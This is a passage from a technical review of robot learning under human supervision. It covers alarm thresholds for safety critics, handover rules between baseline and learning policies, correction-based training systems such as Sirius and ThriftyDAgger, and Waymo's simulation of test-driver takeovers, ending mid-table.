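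Real danger is much rarer than these alarms. Suppose the robot gets into a dangerous situation once every 100 hours and the critic catches 95% of them. The operator would then clear about 3,800 false alarms for each real one, and would probably stop looking carefully long before the real one came. Zhong and colleagues use the miss rate for collisions as their main safety measure, but also require a count of how often the robot stops, backs up or calls for help, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. Other developers set the threshold according to the supervisor's available time.

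Whatever threshold they choose, engineers eventually have to measure how often the whole system fails. Shadow hours do not count towards this measurement, because the human was in control. The Darmstadt calculation works for hours as well as kilometres. After 3,000 hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about one per 1,000 hours. One robot would need 18 weeks of continuous work to reach that total, and ten robots on eight-hour days would need 38 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 hours.

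Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing surroundings can break the Poisson model's assumptions. The test hours must also resemble ordinary use. A team that tests only difficult lifts will overestimate the failure rate unless it weights each kind of lift by how often it occurs. If lifts by the rim fail 10% of the time and make up 2% of all lifts, and other lifts fail 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is $0.02\times0.1+0.98\times0.001$, or about 0.3%.

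The alarm gets harder to calibrate as the robot improves, because failures become rarer. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting the 19 failures needed for a 5% miss rate would take about 19,000 hours, and collecting 99 would take about 99,000. Developers of a reliable robot therefore have to use staged failures, simulated failures or near misses, and show that these resemble real failures.

### Why a control gain is easier to set

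Shadow data can be enough to set a parameter that does not depend on rare failures. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* sets the stiffness of a robot arm in this way. The policy chooses target positions, and a lower-level controller pulls the arm towards each target like a spring, with the control gain as its stiffness. Developers often keep the gain they used when recording the demonstrations, although a softer or stiffer arm might suit the trained policy better.

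The method runs the finished policy over recorded demonstrations, without moving a robot. A simple model of the arm's motion, fitted to the same recordings, estimates how much effort and energy the proposed movements would involve. The 90th percentiles of the demonstrators' own effort and energy serve as budgets. If the policy's effort is $U$ times its budget and its energy is $E$ times its budget, the new stiffness $k'$ follows from the old stiffness $k$:

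$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{U},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}\right),\qquad k'=s^2k.$$

The square appears because a spring's energy grows with the square of its stretch. For a policy with $U=1.2$ and $E=1.96$, $s$ is 0.71 and the stiffness falls by about half.

To check the result, the researchers let the same policies act in a simulator for five episodes per task and recalculated the stiffness from the executed movements.

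| Group of simulated tasks | Stiffness scale from recordings | Stiffness scale from closed-loop runs | Success with the scale from recordings | Success with the closed-loop scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.699 | 0.646 | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Object | 0.461 | 0.460 | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Spatial | 0.531 | 0.546 | 88.3% | 88.1% |

In simulation, average success was 87.9% with the values from recordings and 88.0% with those from closed-loop runs, compared with 78.5% at the original stiffness. On a real arm, the values from recordings raised one policy's success from 50% to 73% over four tasks with ten trials each. The researchers did not calculate closed-loop values for the real arm, so the close match between the two methods has been shown only in simulation.

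The stiffness depends on how hard the policy usually pushes, and every recorded frame adds evidence about that. The demonstrators' movements are the standard for comparison. A safety threshold, however, depends on failures, and a careful operator's recordings may not contain any. Engineers can estimate the effort of a proposed movement from the movement itself, but they can't tell from it whether the pot would slip.

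Small errors also matter less in a stiffness setting than in a safety threshold. In the group with the largest gap, the two stiffness values differed by 8% and the success rates by less than one percentage point. If several kinds of failure score just above the safety threshold, raising it by 8% could leave all of them undetected.

A badly chosen stiffness is also easy to notice. Another tuning rule softened the same real arm much further, and success fell from 50% to 8% in 40 trials. A safety threshold that is too high would probably go unnoticed in 40 trials, because the robot behaves as before until a failure occurs that the alarm should have caught.

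## The Munich experiment in handing over control state by state

In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), Philipp Gassert and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich studied which states to hand over to a policy that is still learning. An existing controller, the baseline, runs the system from the start. A second policy, the learner, trains alongside it and takes over only in states where its expected reward is higher than the baseline's.

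The Munich experiment goes beyond the usual shadow mode because the learner's actions reach the motors in some states while it is still training. The log therefore records the actual outcomes of the learner's actions, but those actions can also cause damage.

An earlier plan, described in the Technical University of Munich's student project notice *Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Shadow Mode* (2023), was closer to silent testing. A person steers a car while the learner practises in the background on a simulated copy of it. The software adjusts the measured distances to other vehicles to fit the copy's position, much as the Darmstadt system does, so other drivers cannot react to the copy here either. The notice says that combining the baseline and the learner will always outperform either alone. The 2024 paper drops the "always" but still claims better performance than either alone,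 as well as low regret (the reward lost by not acting as well as possible) during training.

### Two rules for choosing who acts

Gassert and Althoff tested two switching rules. In one, the learner's network has an extra output $c$ beside its proposed action $a_L$. With $a_B$ as the baseline's action and $\tau$ as a threshold, the robot executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_L & \text{if } c(s)>\tau,\\ a_B & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

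Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5, and the extra output $c$ is 0.2 in open space and 0.8 beside an obstacle. The baseline then drives in open space, and the learner steers beside the obstacle. The reward depends on which controller's action the robot executed, so training can adjust $c$ along with the steering. But $c$ is not a probability, and an engineer can't infer from a value of 0.8 how good the learner is in that state.

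The other rule compares estimated values. A critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and the learner acts if

$$Q(s,a_L)>Q(s,a_B).$$

In a simple example, the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.95 per step. Beside the obstacle, the learner can steer around it and reach the goal in 20 steps, for a discounted return of $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$, while the baseline gets stuck and earns 0, so the learner takes over. In open space, the baseline reaches the goal in 12 steps (0.54) and the learner in 15 (0.46), so the baseline stays in control.

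That example assumes that whoever acts now also acts from then on, but the rule chooses again at every step. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, by Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), uses the same comparison with a policy that imitates human demonstrations as the baseline, and trains the critic to expect the switching:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max\left[Q(s',a'_L),\,Q(s',a'_B)\right].$$

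Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $s'$ the next state, where the two policies propose $a'_L$ and $a'_B$. This estimate is more accurate, but it brings the values of the two choices much closer together. If the baseline acts beside the obstacle for one step and the learner then steers around it, the robot arrives in perhaps 21 steps, for a value of 0.34, instead of 20 steps, for a value of 0.36. An error of 0.02 in the critic is enough to leave the baseline in control. The same error may recur at the next step, leaving the robot stuck.

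### Starting along the baseline's path

Training begins at random points along the baseline's path, which matters most when the only reward is at the goal. An untrained learner that starts far away may never reach the goal by chance, so it can't learn which actions are better. If it starts three steps away, it will sometimes reach the goal, and the critic can then work back from there to estimate the value of earlier states. Other starting points let the learner practice where the baseline has difficulty.

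The method also suits a physical robot. A simulator can place a robot anywhere, but a real one has to be moved to its starting point, and the baseline can do that. However, the baseline can only reach places on its own path. If it always stops in front of an obstacle, no training run starts on the far side, and the learner has to find its own way round before it can practise what comes next.

### A plane with one obstacle

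Gassert and Althoff tested their method in simulation on a reach-avoid task, in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The agent moved on a 10 by 10 plane, with an obstacle in 95% of the scenarios. The baseline gets stuck behind the obstacle, so the learner could do much better by taking over. They trained with a sparse reward, which gives little feedback until the run ends, and with a dense one, which gives feedback throughout. They report that their method trained an effective agent where standard approaches failed.

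A dense reward usually speeds up learning, but it can be misleading in a task like this. If the robot gets a reward for every step closer to the goal, driving straight at the obstacle earns a high reward at first, while a detour initially gives up reward. Using the baseline's path as a guide has the same flaw.

The method did not always work. In the reported failure, the learner relied on the baseline instead of learning the task. Both switching rules allow this. With the extra output, the learner can keep $c$ low, collect whatever reward the baseline earns and get no information about its own steering, because the robot never executes it. The value comparison can similarly keep the learner from taking control. Hu and colleagues explain that if the critic stores each value separately and initially rates the best action below the baseline's, the robot never tries that action and the rating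 never changes.

Their remedy is to choose between the two actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. If the baseline's action is rated 0.5 and the learner's 0.3, and $\beta$ is 10, the learner still acts 12% of the time. This version did better when the policy received positions and other measurements as input. With camera images the strict rule worked well enough, possibly because an update for one image also changes the values of similar images. The obvious drawback on a physical robot is that it sometimes executes the action its own critic rates lower.

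The Munich results come from five training runs, each with a different random seed, which is too few to show how often training fails. A method that fails one time in three would still complete five runs without a failure 13% of the time. All five runs also used the same kind of task, the same baseline and a simulator in which collisions have no real consequences.

### More reward can mean more crashes

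The value comparison accounts for danger only to the extent that the reward does. Suppose the baseline is slow but never crashes, and reaches the goal in 25 steps, worth 0.28. The learner needs 20 steps but crashes in one run out of 20, so its value is $0.95\times0.36\approx0.34$. The rule therefore gives control to the learner, which is the correct choice if the only criterion is expected value.

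Engineers can subtract a penalty for a crash. If crashes happen ten steps in, the penalty has to be more than about twice the reward for reaching the goal for the baseline to keep control. If the crash rate halves, the required penalty more than doubles. The penalty therefore determines how many crashes engineers accept in exchange for speed, and they can easily set it without noticing that tradeoff. A separate safety critic with its own threshold at least makes the limit explicit.

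### When the critic overrates the learner

A critic can also be wrong about the reward. Suppose the learner's action is worth 0.30 and the baseline's is worth 0.50. The critic's estimate for the baseline is exact, but its errors for the learner average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The learner's estimate then exceeds 0.50 in 16% of such states, and in all of these the robot hands over control too early. The problem is probably worse in practice, because training steers the learner towards actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates.

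The critic's underestimates of the learner also last longer than its overestimates, because the baseline keeps driving and nothing corrects them. When the critic overrates the learner, the robot acts, gets a poor result and the estimate falls. A poor result does little harm in simulation, but a real arm may have hit the table before the critic corrects its estimate.

Althoff's institute still lists the Munich paper as a preprint. The nearest hardware test of the idea comes from another group, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), who built on Hu and colleagues' method. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, they used a Franka arm and a baseline trained to imitate 50 to 100 human demonstrations per task. They point out that an untrained critic can overvalue random actions, so their system keeps two critics. The first scores the baseline's action and is frozen after an initial phase in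 which the baseline acts alone. The second scores the learner's action and keeps learning. The robot executes the action with the higher score.

The frozen critic estimates what happens if the baseline acts and then stays in control. This should also help with the close calls described above, because a baseline about to get stuck scores low and gets no credit for a rescue by the learner one step later.

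| Task on the real arm | Baseline alone | One critic for both, as in Hu and colleagues | Separate critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a board | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Picking up a pipe and fitting it | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Packing parts after a change of layout | 35% | 0% | 70% |

Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials, after at most two and a half hours of learning on the robot. Dodeja and colleagues report the best version of each policy they evaluated, so the rates are somewhat high, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 86%. But chance in the trials alone can't explain the gap on the two harder tasks. With one shared critic, the combination ended up worse than the baseline it started from, which state-by-state handover is supposed to prevent.

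The finished system also divided the work sensibly in many runs. In the pipe task, the baseline picked up the pipe and roughly aligned it, and the learner did the tight insertion. In the packing task, the baseline moved the arm between bins, and the learner picked parts from places the demonstrations had not covered.

During training on the peg task with the single critic, the arm twice pushed so hard against the board that it faulted and stopped. The version with separate critics had no such faults. Dodeja and colleagues credit several features, including an added training term that keeps the learner close to the baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much the switching rule contributed. The arm also worked within fixed position limits, and a person reset the scene and judged success.

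Another remedy is to mark down uncertain estimates. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several critics on a fixed dataset and score the learner's action as

$$Q_{\text{med}}-f\,\sigma_Q,\qquad f=m\left(1-e^{-\alpha/\sigma_D}\right).$$

$Q_{\text{med}}$ is the critics' median estimate and $\sigma_Q$ their disagreement. $\sigma_D$ measures how much the total reward varies between recorded runs, and $m$ and $\alpha$ are settings. Suppose the median is 0.60, the disagreement 0.15 and the baseline's value 0.50, with $m=2$ and $\alpha=0.1$. If the total reward varies a lot between runs ($\sigma_D=0.5$), the learner scores 0.55 and acts. If it barely varies ($\sigma_D=0.05$), the learner scores 0.34 and the baseline acts.

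A careful operator's log would fall in the second group, so the learner would rarely get control. That seems right, since the log offers so little variety to learn from. The penalty doesn't guard against errors that all the critics share. If none of them was trained on data that includes a pot slipping, their estimates may be close to each other but wrong.

### Phasing the baseline out

The Munich method leaves the baseline in place wherever it remains better. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, remove it altogether by the end of training. Until then the learner acts at step $k$ of a run if

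$$Q(s,a_L)\ge Q^{\dagger}+\nu\quad\text{or}\quad U\le p\,\lambda^{k}.$$

$Q^{\dagger}$ is the highest value recorded for the learner's proposals so far in the run, $\nu$ is a minimum improvement, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Both $p$ and $\lambda$ rise to 1 over training, after which the learner always acts. The baseline's action is never scored, so an overrated proposal is compared only with the ratings of the learner's earlier proposals.

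When $\lambda$ is below 1, the baseline eventually takes control permanently if the run is long enough. Each new mark must exceed the last by at least $\nu$, and the critic's values have a ceiling, so only a limited number of new marks can be set. The random handovers also eventually stop as $\lambda^k$ shrinks. If the baseline reaches the goal from any state with a given probability, so does the combination. The Munich baseline would not meet this condition because it gets stuck. The argument also requires runs of unlimited length, and Bolychev and colleagues present it as an explanation of their results rather than a guarantee.

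On standard simulated control problems, the Munich method reached the goal more often than the alternatives throughout training. The Munich researchers say that it enforces no safety constraints. Their recommended settings give the learner about 20% of the steps at the start of training. In a run of 200 steps at ten per second, a nearly untrained network would therefore move the robot for about four seconds, mostly near the beginning of the run.

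### A person as the baseline

A conventional controller can compute an action at every step whether or not the robot executes it, but a human operator cannot easily do this. While the learner controls the robot, she would have to keep moving the hand controller as if she were in control, even though the arm she is watching no longer follows her hand. Her movements would soon stop reflecting how she moves when she is in control. At ten decisions a second, control could also switch between her and the learner faster than she can notice.

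Hu's and Dodeja's groups avoid this by training a policy on the person's demonstrations and using it as the baseline. This policy supplies an action at every step, but it only imitates the person, and it succeeded one time in five in the pipe task. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) uses stored actions instead. For each recorded state, it compares the policy's current proposed action with a logged action and trains the policy towards whichever the critic rates higher. The comparison needs no live human action, but it only determines what the policy learns from. The policy still controls the robot during learning, so it can make a mistake even when the critic rates the logged action higher.

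For a shadow test with a human driver, engineers could replace $Q(s,a_B)$ with an estimate of how well the operator usually does from each kind of state. The log contains her outcomes, so this estimate needs no extra action from her. The learner's value is harder to estimate because the critic used for the first handover would have been trained without any outcomes from the learner's actions.

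## Robot arms that learn under a human supervisor

A policy's actions have outcomes only once it controls the robot, so developers usually have a person ready to take over from that point. Sirius, the system described in *Robot Learning on the Job*, uses this kind of supervision from the start and never runs a policy silently. After training on 30 to 80 human demonstrations of a task, the policy controls the arm while an operator watches and takes over when it makes a mistake or seems about to. The operator steers with a SpaceMouse, a small knob that moves and turns in every direction, and hands control back by letting the knob rest.

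### From takeovers to training weights

The researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, work in rounds. While the current policy runs under supervision, a computer trains the next one on everything recorded so far, and the new policy then replaces the old one on the arm. They ran three rounds in their experiments, and each lasted until the operator's corrections filled a third as many time steps as the original demonstrations.

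Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions, and the last 15 robot actions before each takeover, which the researchers call pre-interventions. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so the mistake that prompted the takeover should be among them.

Ordinary imitation learning raises the probability that the policy assigns to each recorded action. Sirius does the same but gives each class its own weight:

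$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,c)\sim D}\left[w(c)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],\qquad w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Here $c$ is the class of a step, $P(c)$ is that class's share of the data, and $P^*(c)$ is the share the researchers want it to have in training. They set $P^*$ to one half for interventions and zero for pre-interventions, keep demonstrations at their recorded share, and give the rest to robot actions. The example weights below are calculated from invented values of $P(c)$.

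| Class | Share of recorded steps | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-interventions | 5% | 0% | 0 |

Each correction counts about 11 times as much in training as an ordinary robot action, and the policy never imitates the actions that made the operator step in. In simulation, the policy performed best when corrections made up half of the weighted training data. The researchers suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data.

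The Sirius paper tested its method on two simulated tasks (fitting a square nut over a column and hanging a wrench on a hook) and two with a real arm (placing gears on shafts and packing a coffee pod into a drawer). Without human help, the resulting policies beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The real-arm result is based on one training run per method and 32 trials per policy. Even a policy that succeeded in all 32 trials could have a true failure rate of 9%.

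The operator steered the arm for a smaller share of the time steps each round, and in the last round the arm placed gears mostly by itself. But this measure of workload includes only the time spent steering, and the operator also had to watch the arm constantly.

Runs with many interventions were the most useful to keep. On the nut task, the researchers capped the memory at 500 of the more than 3,000 runs and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. The policy did at least as well as one trained on all the runs, and training converged twice as fast.

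### A takeover as a risk label

The operator and the robot together completed every task, so the data contains no failures for a safety critic to learn from. An offline reinforcement learning method, which has to estimate the value of each action from the log, did poorly on the same data, even when the researchers added a small penalty for the moments just before an intervention.

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, use takeovers to make up for the missing failures. They label the states just before each takeover as failures and train a classifier to recognise them. In the notation used for safety critics, $c=1$ then means that the operator was about to take over, whether or not a failure would have followed. The label would match real failures if she took over before every one and at no other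 time.

The classifier has three categories: failure, normal operation and human intervention. Interventions happen in much the same situations as failures, such as when a gear is half on its shaft. Liu and colleagues found that separating interventions from failures made the classifier more accurate.

The system also learns a model of how the scene changes with each action, so that it can warn the operator in advance. At every step, it runs the policy inside this model to generate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It alerts the operator if the predicted states are too far from anything in the demonstrations. It also alerts her if the average failure score exceeds 0.6 in at least five of the last ten states, a rule that suppresses brief false alarms. The operator then watches and decides whether to take over. The first round needs full supervision, because the classifier has no labels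 until someone has intervened.

Liu and colleagues compared the monitor with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier system from the University of California, Berkeley, designed to call a person only when needed (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). Both systems got the same number of interventions. The table gives the success rate of robot and human together in the third round.

| Task | Sirius monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
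|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (real arm) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real arm) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

In a separate test, an operator supervised complete runs, and the researchers compared her interventions with the monitor's alarms. They calculated a score by dividing the number of steps that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, which was higher than every other monitor on all four tasks but still low. If the operator and the monitor each flagged 100 steps, a score of 0.32 would mean that they had about 48 in common.

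The alarms also matched the takeovers only loosely in time. On the nut task, where the team never failed in the third round, the average distance between an alarm and the nearest takeover was 89 steps. A high success rate for the team is therefore weak evidence that the alarms are well timed. A roughly timed alarm may be enough for these slow tasks, where a person can usually undo a mistake, but probably not for a pot that is already sliding out of the gripper.

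### Calling a person on a budget

ThriftyDAgger starts from the time that people have available. It calls a person when a state is new or when the policy's chance of success looks low. To measure novelty, Hoque and colleagues train several policies on different samples of the human data and check how much their proposed actions differ. Risk is one minus a critic's estimate of discounted success:

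$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q_{\mathcal G}(s,a),$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of states that count as finishing the task. The robot asks for help when either score exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. The stricter rule for handing back keeps the robot from asking for help again a moment later.

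The user chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The software then sets each threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores the policy has produced so far.

If the budget is 10% and the record has 1,000 steps, the software sets the risk threshold so that the 100 highest risk scores exceed it, then does the same for novelty. If 40 steps are in both groups, the two rules together flag 160 steps, or 16%. Depending on the overlap, the total can range from 10% to 20%. Hoque and colleagues report exceeding a 1% budget in a simulated task, where novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

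The budget also limits only the number of calls, while the length of each call depends on the rule for handing back control. In the same task, where the arm threads a ring over a cylinder, the person supplied 43.6 of the 103.6 actions in an average successful training run, or 42%, although the budget was 1%. In the final test, with a finished policy, the person still supplied 20% of the actions. Hoque and colleagues argue that the number of calls is the right thing to limit when switching attention is a greater burden than making the correction. But a manager who read a 10% budget as six minutes of work an hour would hire too few people.

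A budget can't guarantee safety, because the software ranks all the states the robot has visited without information about which ones lead to failure. If 250 of the 1,000 states are dangerous, 160 flags must miss at least 90 of them. If the policy improves until only five are dangerous, at least 155 flags are unnecessary, and the five may still go unflagged. Unlike a conformal threshold, a budget limits the number of calls and lets the miss rate vary.

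Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then tolerate more risk only because of staffing. For an arm learning to thread rings, this leads to a few failed attempts, but a robot that could injure someone should stop work instead.

The method made good use of people's attention. After training, the policy threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a human-gated method and 24 for plain imitation. With a person on call, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. A da Vinci surgical robot routed a cable around pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

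In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robot arms while playing a card-matching game, and software decided when they should step in. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. The average was 5.1 when the participants had no game and watched the robots continuously, deciding for themselves when to step in. The software picked better moments than the people did because watching three arms at once is hard. The robots were idle for an average of 26 steps, which is harmless for a simulated arm but would be dangerous for a car in traffic.

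### Why one risk threshold misfires

Liu and colleagues noticed a fault in ThriftyDAgger's risk score when they used it as a baseline. The critic's estimate of success tends to rise as the robot gets closer to finishing, so a fixed threshold raises false alarms early in the task and misses failures near the end.

The discount alone can produce this pattern. Take $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy that is certain to succeed in 100 steps. Its score at the start is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, for a risk of 0.63. Ten steps before the end, a policy with only a 60% chance of success scores $0.6\times0.99^{10}\approx0.54$, for a risk of 0.46. With a risk threshold of 0.5, the robot would call a person in the first case, where success is certain, but not in the second, where it has a 40% chance of failing. Discounting makes distant failure look less likely in Recovery RL, but here it makes distant success look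 less likely, so every long task looks risky at the start.

A threshold that suits one task may also be wrong for the next. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended Sirius to a single policy that performs 12 household tasks in simulation, or 10 tasks with real arms. All the alarms use one model that predicts how scenes change, which is trained on many tasks and then frozen. One alarm uses a small classifier for each task that learns from recent takeovers. The other fires when the predicted scene is unlike earlier data from that task.

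The second alarm adapts to the operators' workload. If the robot controls a share $u$ of the steps in a task, the alarm threshold is the distance at percentile

$$\theta=95.2-17.7\,e^{-3.2u}$$

of the distances in a validation set. (The paper prints the human's share in place of $u$, but that version would make the alarm more lenient on the worst tasks, the opposite of what the text describes.) For a task in which people do half the work, $\theta$ is 91.6, so about 8% of states like those in the validation set would set off the alarm. When people do a tenth of the work, about 6% would.

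Over three rounds, the policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arms. With people available to help, the combined success rate exceeded 95% in both settings. The experiments involved five operators and one model of arm.

The adaptive rule takes a falling share of human control as a sign that the policy is improving, but the share can also fall because the supervisor has stopped paying attention, as happened before the Uber test-car crash in Tempe in 2018. Both alarms would then become less sensitive while the supervisor was inattentive, because fewer takeovers would loosen the novelty alarm and leave the classifier with fewer failure labels.

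### Late, early and impatient supervisors

Sirius assumes a reaction time of two seconds. If a supervisor takes four seconds to notice that the arm is approaching the pot at a bad angle, Sirius discards the last 15 actions, but the 15 bad ones before them enter the training data as ordinary robot behaviour. If she reacts in half a second, Sirius labels about 11 harmless actions as failures.

How long a supervisor takes to intervene depends on the kind of mistake, so a longer fixed window before each takeover would not suit every mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who tolerates errors until their sum reaches a threshold. If each step adds an error of 0.1, a supervisor with a threshold of 1.5 takes over after 15 steps and one with a threshold of 3 after 30. A single large enough error makes either take over at once. Under this model, the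 window should be longer for slow drifts than for sudden slips.

People also step in when nothing dangerous is happening. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot had usually been making less progress than normal just before they took over, so they were often reacting to a stall. A safety critic trained on these takeovers would learn to flag slowness, and it might score a policy that pauses to get a firmer grip on a pot as riskier than one that rushes.

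The human supervisors' corrections were not reliably better than what the robot was about to do. The human's action beat the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference estimate of the best achievable result. That estimate measures progress on the task, so it may undervalue a cautious move that a safety engineer would welcome. Still, the result is a problem for any method that treats each correction as the right answer.

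*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models when a supervisor chooses to intervene and learns from her inaction as well as her corrections. A handful of interventions is enough to train a policy this way. However, inaction signals approval only if she was watching and would have objected to a mistake, and a log of control signals does not record where she was looking.

Even when a takeover is perfectly timed, the log doesn't show how bad the failure would have been. Suppose an operator takes over 20 times because the robot's pot of boiling water is wobbling, and never drops it. Left alone, the robot might have recovered 14 times, dropped the pot on the floor five times and spilled the water on someone once. All 20 takeovers get the same label in the log. A threshold calibrated on these labels can limit the share of takeovers the alarm misses, but it gives the takeover that prevented the serious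 accident no more weight than any of the 14 that were unnecessary.

Engineers can recover some of the outcomes lost to interventions by letting the policy fail when failure is harmless. *ALOE* (2026) describes a procedure for training a general-purpose policy on tasks that include handling a phone. The supervisor takes over when the robot is about to do something unsafe, such as dropping the phone, and that attempt ends early. If the policy is merely failing or running out of time, she doesn't intervene. Afterward, she restores the scene to its state at the failure and demonstrates how to recover. The resulting data include harmless failures, but the supervisor still cuts dangerous ones short.

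### Corrections for general-purpose policies

The Berkeley and Austin systems date from 2021 to 2024, and even the largest covered only about a dozen tasks. Since 2025, much of the work has been on vision-language-action models, which start with broad skills but still fail on particular tasks. This work uses human interventions mainly to improve the policy, and methods differ in how much they rely on the human's judgment.

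*π*0.6* (2025) introduced RECAP, a training method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A value function estimates how well an attempt is likely to go from each point. RECAP then labels each action as better or worse than expected and gives the policy that label as an extra input. Engineers can later set the label to "better" so that the policy produces actions of that kind.

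*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this recipe to humanoid robots in shops and gives every human correction a positive mark, whatever the value function estimates. This teaches the robot to recover from trouble. But if the *Q-OIL* figures also hold for shop work, 30% to 48% of those marks would go to actions no better than the robot's own.

If a run that a person rescued counts as a success, the value function could overestimate how well the robot would do alone, as a safety critic trained on an operator's log does. *ALOE* avoids this by ending the attempt when the person takes over.

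Other methods infer less from each takeover. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a method called APO treats a takeover as a preference between actions, while Hi-ORS drops attempts that ended badly and keeps successful corrections. In *BEE* (2026), how closely the policy must follow the human depends on the direction of movement. When people guide a plug into a socket, for instance, they might all align it sideways the same way but approach at different speeds. The policy would then have to stay close to the human alignment but could choose its own speed. On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the same amount of data. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

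Collecting corrections still takes a robot and a person's time, and *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that the need for physical robots makes it hard to collect them from many users and places at once. One response is to learn more from each correction. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), the person adds a comment in words, and a model that handles both images and language proposes explanations for the takeover, for example that the robot should not tilt a mug while putting it down. The software turns the explanation into a penalty that applies only during that part of the task. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method.

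A comment of this kind would also make a better risk label than the takeover alone. A record of takeovers doesn't show whether the operator stepped in because "it was about to spill" or because "it was taking too long", and only the first kind of takeover belongs in a safety critic's training data.

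## Waymo's path from test drivers to driverless cars

Waymo, a self-driving car company that began as a Google project in 2009, tests its software by letting it drive on public roads with a trained test driver at the wheel. When the driver takes over, engineers later use simulation to estimate what the software would have done and what would have happened without the takeover.

Unlike the software behind Darmstadt's virtual cars, Waymo's software controls the real car until the test driver takes over. Other road users have been reacting to its driving up to that point, so only the few seconds after the takeover are hypothetical.

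### Restarting the software at the takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of how the car would have moved without the takeover. The simulation starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, then runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data. The researchers used the software version that was driving at the time. Later versions incorporated lessons from the same takeovers, so their results would have been misleading.

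A program then compares the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of all other road users. If the paths never overlap, the takeover counts as contact-free. Any overlap counts as a collision, but it may be an artefact, as in the Darmstadt simulations.

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk, with another car following. The test driver decides that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the simulation, the software stays in control and slows much more before driving on. The following car didn't have to brake on the real road, so its recorded path may run through the simulated Waymo car.

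Suppose, with invented numbers, that both cars travel at 12 m/s (43 km/h), 15 m apart, and the software would have braked at 3 m/s² to a speed of 3 m/s. The recorded car behind reaches the simulated one after about 3.2 seconds. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded car's path with a model of how a human driver would try to avoid the collision. If the modelled driver brakes as hard as the car in front and to the same speed, the gap shrinks by 9 m for every second of delay, so a response within about 1.7 seconds avoids the collision.

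Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different events, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. It calibrates them on recorded collisions and near-collisions involving human drivers. If a collision still occurs, engineers estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of impact and what the car hit.

### What 6.1 million miles contained

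Waymo's published data come from driving in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles there with trained test drivers in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo has long since replaced the software behind these results, but few companies have published takeover data in such detail.

Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, including every touch, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Two of the 29 were real collisions that happened after a takeover, but Waymo counted them by their simulated outcomes, which were worse.

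The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since it showed contact in 29, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons, so takeovers are again a poor label for danger.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
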